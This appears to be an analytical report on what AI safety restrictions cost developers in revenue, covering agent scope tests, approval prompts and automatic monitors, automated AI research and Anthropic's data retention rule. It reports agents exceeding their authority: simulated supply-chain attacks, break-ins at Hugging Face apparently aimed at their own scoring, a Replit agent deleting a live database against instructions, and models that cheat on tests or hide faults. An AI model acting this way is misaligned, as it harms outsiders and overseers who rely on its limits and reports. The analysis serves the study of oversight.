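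These agents were all in tests or in training, not working for paying customers, and in the July cases the developers had given them hacking tasks, which ordinary businesses rarely do. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's coding agent would do something similar. They are better evidence about oversight, because the developers know these models better than any customer does and still learned of some of the break-ins days or months late.

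### Two tests of whether agents stay within bounds

Two tests of how often agents go beyond what their users authorised gave opposite rankings for the same two models. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted something out of scope in 56% of runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. In a simulation run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attack, which nobody had asked for, involved tampering with software that the targets relied on.

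OpenAI's figure covers attempted attacks, whereas the institute's covers only completed ones. A weaker model could try often but seldom succeed. For example, if it tried in half of its runs and succeeded in one attempt out of eight, it would complete the attack in about 6% of runs. That might explain Sol's low score in the British test.

It can't explain Astra's high one, because a model that never tries can't succeed. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so later training or the missing classifiers may explain some of the gap. The tasks may also have differed in how clearly they marked the boundary, or in how much the model could gain by crossing it. If so, OpenAI may have taught Astra to respect limits mainly in situations like those in its own test.

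Even taken at face value, a score of zero rules out only fairly common failures. An agent that never went out of bounds in 300 runs could still do so about once in every 100.

### What each restraint takes from the product

Making an agent ask for approval before it acts removes much of the reason to buy one, and it is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and people who nearly always click yes tend to stop reading. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention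 but lets some actions happen before anyone objects.

A developer can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes by narrowing its permissions, for example to one folder and a short list of websites. In coding, this can even improve the product, because an agent that can't reach anything important doesn't need to ask for approval as often. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that this kind of confinement cut approval requests by 84% in Anthropic's own use.

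The same restraint reduces the usefulness of an office agent more. Rijo reports that Anthropic sells Claude Cowork as an agent that reads files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step tasks. A version that could open only one folder would be little use to someone who wants it to take figures from a sales system, update a spreadsheet and email the result. Anthropic is merging Cowork into its main Claude app, so more customers will want agents with this much access.

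Automatic stops replace the person with another model, which checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous or unauthorised. They reduce the product's usefulness the least. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, but it can usually try another way without waiting for a person.

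Auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Catching the rest is a clear gain for a customer who would otherwise have switched off all approvals, but relying on auto mode could be a loss for one who had been reading every request carefully. Automatic stops are cheap enough that a developer has good reason to adopt them on its own, as the firm in the one-firm model did with its cheap restriction. But as customers trust these stops more, fewer people will be watching when one fails.

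### An AI that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed not building the most capable AI systems as agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One forms theories that could explain the data it has seen, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own and would take no actions in the world. Because it would weigh many theories, it should be less likely to give a wrong answer confidently.

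This goes further than Karnofsky's idea of AI as a tool, which relied on a person to review each suggestion. Bengio and his co-authors also want to train the system to have no reason to steer people through its answers. If that worked, scientists could still ask it which experiment would be most informative, or how likely a drug was to be toxic.

This restraint removes more from the product than any of the others. Customers could ask why a program crashes, but they would have to fix it and run the tests without an agent. As a crude estimate based on Anthropic's figures for Enterprise users, if heavy Claude Code users spent only as much as other users, Anthropic would lose about 95% of its revenue from those heavy users. The actual loss might be smaller, because some would pay more for very good advice, but it would probably still be large.

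A second version of the proposal would take much less away from customers. Before an ordinary agent takes an action, a Scientist AI could estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. The customer keeps the agent and accepts some blocked actions, much as with auto mode. The benefit depends on whether the checker is more trustworthy than the agent and no less capable, so that it can judge the agent's plans. No one appears to have built a Scientist AI that comes close to frontier models, so neither condition can be tested yet.

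Gwern's argument applies here too, because someone could turn a question-answering system into an agent by connecting it to a simple program that asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Bengio and his co-authors accept that people could misuse their system this way, and they call for safeguards. A developer that sold such a system openly would therefore give up most of its agent revenue, and a customer could still recreate part of the danger by building an agent from it.

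### Whether customers will pay for agents that stay in bounds

An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so safety work that prevents this should help sales. If it does, developers will fix the problem to keep their customers.

There is evidence for this. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, a software company, deleted an investor's live database after he had told it to change nothing. He noticed within days and complained in public. Fortune reported that Replit's chief executive apologised and that the company began separating test databases from live ones. OpenAI also seems to have put real effort into keeping its Astra model within bounds, as suggested by a drop from 56% to zero in its own test.

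The pattern depends on the customer noticing failures. If an agent commits one serious unauthorised act per 100,000 runs, a customer who starts 1,000 runs a year would expect to see one such act in a century. The customer would see no difference between this agent and a rival ten times safer, and so would have no reason to pay for the added safety.

Some failures can also go unnoticed because the program still runs. Veracode, a security company, tested code from more than 100 models in its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* and found security flaws in 45% of the samples. Newer and larger models wrote code that worked much more often but was hardly any more secure. Those models are now old, and today's are far better at finding flaws when asked to look. Still, the result is what one would expect if developers improve what buyers can see, since a buyer knows at once whether a program runs but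 may never learn that it is easy to break into.

Training against the failures that customers report could make this worse. An agent that learns people object to visible shortcuts may stop taking shortcuts, or it may take only those that people miss. A customer's acceptance tests are a kind of scoring system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so to learn about their own scoring system.

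The harm may also fall on outsiders. Neither Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's test, nor the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had any part in the tests. If each serious act does $1 million of damage, then at one act in 100,000 runs the expected damage is $10 a run. A customer who bore all of it would pay up to $10 more on a $160 run for an agent that never did such things. If nine-tenths of the damage fell on outsiders, the customer would pay only up to $1 more. Having an employee approve the agent's actions for even an hour would cost more than either amount, so a sensible customer turns the approvals off.

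The developer is better placed than its customers to notice serious acts, because it can look for patterns across a million runs a day. Ten such acts a day is a lot if it can recognise them. It also has a reputation to lose, and in the one-firm model, ordinary incidents can give a firm reason to adopt a restriction that it would reject if it considered only catastrophes. The objection is therefore probably right about failures that are common or easy to see, which are most of what users complain about today. It is much weaker for rare acts that leave the customer satisfied but harm someone else. To find those, a developer has to keep and examine records of its customers' work, and Anthropic has agreed with some customers to store none.

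## AI research automation: a capability developers use more than they sell

In AI research automation, models do part of the work of AI research by suggesting ideas, coding and running experiments, and interpreting the results. The main user is the developer, which earns money from this work only later, when it sells the better model that the research produces. The developer can restrict what customers do with a model and still use it without those restrictions to build the next one.

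This changes the first step of the four-step argument, because customers pay for the finished model and few of them care how much of it other models built. Classifiers and identity checks on customers therefore don't reduce the risk. To reduce it, the developer has to restrict its own staff and agents, which delays its next model.

The risk can also begin before there is anything to sell. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. Its staff were already using unreleased models to speed up their research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

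### How faster research becomes revenue

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That share is about $13.6 billion.

Anthropic's revenue growth gives a rough estimate of what it is worth to have each new model a month sooner. Revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 14% a month. If all of that growth came from better models, a company one month behind on the same path would earn 12% less, or about $2 billion in the quarter. The true figure is probably lower, because revenue also grows when a company adds sales staff or computing power.

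Anthropic also has purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News reports that the company must pay at least $417 billion for rented chips and servers no matter how its business performs.

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He equates this with recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. That reading may go too far, because Anthropic said in the amended filing that it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely for fully autonomous model-building without meaningful human oversight or understanding,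 according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 30 November Amodei called the fully autonomous version "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic can pursue most of the commercial gain by automating more and more of the research while keeping people in charge. It told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints.

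OpenAI has similar aims. In September 2026 it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

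Outsiders can already get much of the same skill by buying coding agents, and some use Claude more directly to build rival models. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers probably include other labs that train their models on Claude's responses. The estimate comes to roughly $2 billion for the first nine months of the year across all kinds of violation, far less than Anthropic earned from its recent models in the third quarter alone.

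### What the developers measure

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans supervised this work, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

By Amdahl's law, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast even if the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time at all. A larger speed-up would require Claude to help with the other 74% too. Anthropic's staff described something similar when they told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

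The share of code that Claude writes is even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions, according to Financial Express. But Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argued that eight times as much code need not mean much faster research. By the same law, instantaneous coding would at most double the output of a researcher who had spent half their time coding. The rest of the extra code would have to be for work that nobody thought worth the effort when code took longer to write, such as testing weaker ideas.

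Staff estimates are higher still. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them. Even if the answers were accurate, the company's research as a whole would speed up much less. For example, if 55% of the work became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, research would be only about twice as fast.

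METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk from research automation was very low, but judged the evidence inadequate because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic also has reasons to err in either direction, since a high estimate of research automation impresses investors and a low one keeps the company under the thresholds in its own safety framework.

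### An outside estimate of the pace

The best check on these figures is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

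METR relied largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, it judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

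METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would still be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

Other estimates vary with the models included.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
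| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, including newer unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The first row comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), thought OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. Naam's doubts predate METR's assessment and concern a different company, but the 1.4 figure is also a reason not to assume the whole industry has doubled its pace.

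METR may have overstated the change even at Anthropic. The index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a model can grade. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that progress on "messy" tasks may be slower. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

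Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, which means a developer has good reason to keep secret the evidence the public most needs to judge this risk.

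### How faster research adds risk

Faster research leaves less time to test each model. Suppose a developer finishes a model every six months and takes two months to test it. If research becomes twice as fast but testing does not, the developer finishes a model every three months, and each still takes two months to test. It can then test less, or leave each model unused for most of the time before the next one is finished. In its amended S-1, Anthropic warned that it might develop models faster than it could develop, test and implement suitable safety measures.

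A model that helps build its successor can also pass on its flaws. Developers train models on practice tasks and use programs to grade the results, and models can write both the tasks and the grading programs. If a model that tends to cheat on tests writes the grading program, the program may reward the same kind of cheating, and the successor may learn it. A careful reviewer could catch this, but reviewers are already short of time.

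As people do less of the work, fewer of them understand it. Anthropic says in the filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people may struggle to understand and control them (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). People could then have formal authority over a project without knowing enough to notice when something goes wrong.

These dangers grow if each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose the first model takes six months to build, and each new model makes research 25% faster. Each model may also need more research than the last, because researchers have already used the easiest ideas. If each needs 10% more, it takes 88% as long to build as the last (1.10/1.25), and the tenth model takes less than two months. If each needs 40% more, it takes 12% longer than the last, and the tenth takes almost 17 months.

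So the loop speeds up only if the gain in research speed outpaces the growing difficulty. Shortages could also slow it, since an experiment that a model writes in seconds may still have to wait weeks for chips. METR looked for such limits in algorithms, computing power and data, and found no evidence of significant ones over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding had changed several times during the assessment.

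Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. His projection extends far beyond the six-month rise it is based on. The remaining work is also likely to be the hardest to automate, since developers presumably hand over the easier tasks first. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

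### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for automated research, which a developer can reach in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which has three conditions, as Zinner explains:

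- Anthropic observes or expects a year's progress to equal two years' progress at the baseline pace. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably produce even greater acceleration.

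The last condition requires Anthropic to judge whether a feedback loop is likely. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet the first condition, because the threshold concerns how quickly models improve.

Anthropic's statements about this threshold changed quickly. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

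On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in the first amendment to its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the definition. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements can both be true because Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

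It makes sense for a developer to base safeguards partly on the acceleration it expects, because benchmark scores rise only after the research that raised them, and waiting for proof would mean applying safeguards late. Anthropic admitted in the first amendment that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But forecasts are harder to check than results. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

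Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. The policy also calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether models behave as intended, and externally reviewed risk reports. These measures could make hidden flaws easier to find, and most of them would hardly slow research. The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

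The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for spending heavily on computing power to speed up its own research. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he also pointed out that a compliance framework the company had created contained no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made, including strict biology filtering and delaying Mythos. Those two examples are weak answers to Calvin's point about internal use, because they mainly restrict or delay what customers can get from a model.

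### What internal restraint would take away

If Anthropic stopped using AI in its research, and METR's central guesses are right, its pace would fall from 2 to about 1.2 times the old rate. The progress it now makes in a year would take 20 months. Few companies would accept that delay unless their rivals did the same.

A developer could instead make each new model wait before it helps build the next one. This would slow research much less, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a one-month wait would lose about three days of progress. A developer with six new models a year would fall about 16 days behind each year. By the test in the one-firm model, many firms would accept that delay for a modest reduction in risk.

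A developer loses more research time by waiting when the new model is a larger improvement. If the model would double the pace of research, the same wait would set research back 15 days. The developer would therefore feel the most pressure to shorten the wait for the models that most needed testing. The wait lowers risk only if the tests can find the model's problems and the developer acts on the results.

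### Whether automation could pay for safety

The same agents could also speed up safety research, such as alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to advance alignment as well as deep learning, the method behind current models. If safety work keeps pace with capability work, faster research need not make models less safe.

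If automation doubles the speed of both capabilities and safety research, safety researchers get twice as much done each month but have half as many months per model. The amount of safety work behind each model stays the same, even if newer models are more dangerous and need more of it. If capabilities research doubles in speed but safety research becomes only 1.3 times as fast, the safety work per model falls by 35%.

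A developer can make up the difference by giving safety research more computing power. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research computing power from about 6%, the July figure, to 12%, everything else would have about 6% less. That would be a fairly small sacrifice for a company whose research had just become twice as fast, but doubling safety's computing power would not double the number of people who could judge the results.

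Automation should help most with safety work whose results are easy to check. Anthropic wants its internal testing to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. An agent can try thousands of wordings, and anyone can confirm that one of them worked. Confirming that a model has no hidden goals is much harder, because a search that finds none may simply have been poor. METR's distinction between well-specified and messy tasks suggests that models may improve more slowly at this kind of work.

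A model that has learned to hide a fault during testing may judge its successor poorly, and its alignment results could mislead the people who rely on them. Developers could have an older model that they trust more check the work. But the older model would usually be less capable, and the faster models improve, the more it is likely to miss.

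## What restrictions have cost in revenue

When a developer restricts its own research, it delays future revenue. When it restricts what customers can do, it may lose revenue at once, in any of five ways:

- Refused work: the developer can't bill for what its safeguards block. Anthropic has published how often its classifiers wrongly refuse requests, but apparently not what the refused work would have earned.
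- Lost customers: some buyers fail a check, and others leave because they dislike a rule. Anthropic has given a rough figure for one group, the Chinese-owned companies it stopped serving in 2025.
- Late launches: a model that goes on sale later starts earning later. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It does not seem to have said what the delay cost.
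- Monitoring: classifiers need computing power, and people have to investigate what they flag. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If its newer classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running its models, they cost less than $90 million over those six months.
- Data rules: a developer that stores customers' data to look for misuse loses customers that can't allow it. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem without publishing the lost sales.

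Developers have published little about the revenue they have lost to restrictions, so most estimates have to start from total revenue and from events that changed what customers could buy.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order cited national security and applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to finanzen.at's *Nach Anweisung der US-Regierung* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. Its other models stayed on sale. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 returned after about 18 days.

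Anthropic said officials had not explained their concern in detail. It believed they had learned of a way to get around some of Fable's safeguards, mainly by asking the model to read a program and find or fix its bugs. The company replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

The shutdown is the closest thing to an experiment on how much revenue a restriction costs, because the government chose the date and customers needed the models as much as they had the day before. OpenAI also faced a restriction, and at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. This may have reduced Anthropic's losses, since many customers who lost Fable could not switch to OpenAI's newest model.

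Neither company seems to have published how much revenue it lost. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the June restrictions and warns that similar ones could follow. Its warning of "material revenue losses" refers to a separate dispute with the government that began in February, as Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) makes clear.

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.56 billion, or about $127 million a day. If 10% of it depended on the disabled models, and half of that spending moved to other Claude models, Anthropic would have lost about $6.4 million a day, or $114 million over 18 days. Both assumptions are guesses, so the table shows the loss for a range of values.

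| Share of revenue that depended on the disabled models | Loss if 80% of it moved to other Claude models | Loss if 50% moved | Loss if 20% moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $23m | $57m | $91m |
| 10% | $46m | $114m | $183m |
| 30% | $137m | $343m | $549m |

The true loss was probably towards the top left of the table. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. Subscribers also kept paying their monthly fee unless they cancelled. The loss could still have been larger, because Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people already used the model, and its customers adopt new models quickly.

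Even the largest loss in the table is less than 5% of the quarter's revenue. But a short shutdown costs less than a lasting restriction, because customers who expect a model to return have little reason to move their work elsewhere. At $6.4 million a day, Anthropic would have lost about $2.3 billion over a year.

### A data rule that some customers could not accept

Anthropic introduced another restriction with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It would keep every customer's prompts and the models' responses for 30 days to look for misuse, though it promised not to train on them. Many businesses previously had zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic stored nothing.

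Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company wanted the data. A sophisticated attacker can split an operation into many harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts. An attacker can also steal a business's login details and pass for an ordinary employee. A system that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it would miss both.

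Anthropic expected its data retention rule to hurt sales. It wrote in a report that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)" (quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). The S-1 discusses the problem around page 49, according to Mowshowitz. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* also reports that Anthropic named the rule as a risk to its success.

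Anthropic's data retention requirement deterred some customers. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models covered by the requirement, and privacy rules prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting them, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic describes the effect more mildly, saying that businesses generally understood the value of keeping the data but that many, especially in regulated industries, found such models difficult to use. OpenAI had not followed Anthropic's policy, and in August it offered zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

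On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The data is still kept for 30 days, but the customer can store it in its own cloud account and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data periodically and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds signs of an attack. The customer can read the relevant exchanges and decide what to do, but Anthropic can't see the data behind the alert. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying the company had spent hundreds of hours working on the alternative with customers.

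The new system preserves much of the safeguard. It should work well when login details are stolen, since the victim has good reason to act on the alert. It may work less well when the customer ignores the alert or is the one misusing the model.

Anthropic also relaxed its data-storage rule before the replacement was ready. Eligible customers could use Fable with no stored data from 1 September, but the early version of the new system arrived only on 23 November. For almost 12 weeks, some of Anthropic's largest customers could therefore use Fable without a safeguard that the company had considered necessary. This is one of the clearest examples of the pressure in the four-step argument, because Anthropic knew why the data mattered, customers' objections made it change course, and a rival's offer made the rule harder to keep.

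The lost sales were probably modest, because the rule did not apply to Anthropic's Opus models. A bank that refused to let Anthropic store its data could keep using Opus, so Anthropic lost only the extra amount the bank would have spent on Fable. If regulated customers provide a fifth of revenue and would have spent 10% more with Fable, the rule would cost about $340 million a quarter, based on third-quarter revenue.

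The loss could be much larger if a big customer left. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Each of the five spent about $185 million a month on average, so losing one for a month would cost more than the June shutdown did under the central assumptions.

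### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The retention rule took effect just before this slowdown, but revenue over a longer period does not suggest that safety restrictions caused it. In the table, the figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from subtracting published quarterly figures from published totals.

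| Quarter | Revenue | Added since the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4bn | | |
| Fourth, 2025 | about $2.0bn | about $0.6bn | about 46% |
| First, 2026 | $4.72bn | about $2.7bn | about 130% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56bn | $6.84bn | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96bn | $5.40bn | 47% |

Anthropic grew at about the same rate in late 2025, well before the retention rule existed. Growth in the first half of 2026 was unusually fast and could hardly have lasted, since a company growing 144% every quarter would be 35 times as large after a year.

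The size of the shortfall depends on how much growth one expected. If Anthropic had kept growing by 144%, it would have earned about $11 billion more in the third quarter than it did. If it had added as many dollars as in the second quarter, it would have earned only $1.4 billion more. The second comparison is more reasonable, and by that measure even the estimated $340 million lost to the retention rule would explain about a quarter of the shortfall. The actual share was probably smaller, because Anthropic relaxed the rule with a month of the quarter left.

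The June shutdown can't explain much of the slowdown either, because it fell almost entirely in the second quarter. It lowered that quarter's revenue, which made third-quarter growth look slightly faster. If the shutdown reduced revenue by $114 million, third-quarter growth would have been 45% without it instead of 47%. Only customers who left in June and stayed away would have lowered third-quarter revenue.

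Lower prices had a larger effect, which Anthropic did measure. The company said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 40% of the $1.4 billion shortfall. Customers also use more when prices fall, so the net effect was probably smaller.

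Competition helps explain the discounts. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models processed more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April.

Mowshowitz mentions the retention rule but puts more weight on the quality of the models. He says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra only became available in September, so it can explain little of what happened in July and August. The weakness of Anthropic's models could have mattered all quarter, especially for customers who turned down Fable because of the retention rule and were left with Opus. If so, the rule and the weaker models each increased the other's effect, and it is hard to estimate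 how much revenue was lost to either one.

Mowshowitz also notes claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Anthropic's 2025 revenue offers little support for this, since the company earned more in the third quarter than in the whole first half. But it was growing so fast that a summer dip might not have shown up in its quarterly totals.

Computing power was also short. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term deals, which costs it much more than long-term capacity. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may be unable to serve its customers adequately without enough computing power, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). But it was able to buy the extra capacity, so the shortage clearly reduced its profit but may not have reduced its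 sales. A company that is turning away customers also has little reason to cut prices, unless its new model does each task more cheaply, as Opus 5.5 does.

The comparison with OpenAI is also some evidence against blaming safety rules for lost revenue. OpenAI offered zero retention during the quarter and grew by nearly 50%, about the same rate as Anthropic. OpenAI was recovering from a weak first half and had restrictions of its own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule. Still, if the rule had driven away a large share of Anthropic's business, the gap between the two companies' growth rates would probably have been bigger.

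Monthly revenue would help settle the question. If the retention rule mattered a great deal, spending by banks and law firms should have risen sharply after 1 September. Anthropic calculates a more frequent measure, which multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 months of subscriptions. But the November amendment to the S-1 left the October figure blank, according to National Law Review (2026). These figures for May to November could also show how deep the June dip was.

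### Customers and uses that Anthropic turned away

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it does not serve. The Financial Times reported that an Anthropic executive expected this to reduce revenue by low hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2026, Amodei put the loss at several hundred million.

If the ban cost $200 million to $300 million a year, that was about 4% to 5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2025. The cost may have grown since. If the banned companies had increased their spending ninefold in a year, as existing customers did, they would now bring in $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion a year. A developer that restricts sales early in a period of rapid growth can therefore lose far more than it first estimates.

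The ban is the best-documented sacrifice of revenue, but it provides little evidence about whether profitable capabilities can be separated from dangerous ones. It excludes customers based on ownership rather than use, so a Chinese-owned clothing company loses access along with a military supplier. Anthropic presented the ban as a national security measure, but it also benefited Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese AI companies to use Claude to develop rival products.

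Anthropic has similarly mixed motives for limiting distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It forbids customers to train competing models this way, and so loses the fees that distillers would have paid. Anthropic earned roughly $2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who broke its terms of service, which is an upper estimate of what stricter enforcement would cost. Distillation probably accounts for only part of that revenue, and the limits evidently did not keep all of these customers out, since Anthropic received the money.

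Even a developer that cared only about long-term profit would probably limit distillation, because a rival that sells a cheaper copy can take away more revenue than it paid for the answers it copied. Limiting distillation also helps safety, because the copy may have Claude's dangerous skills without its safeguards.

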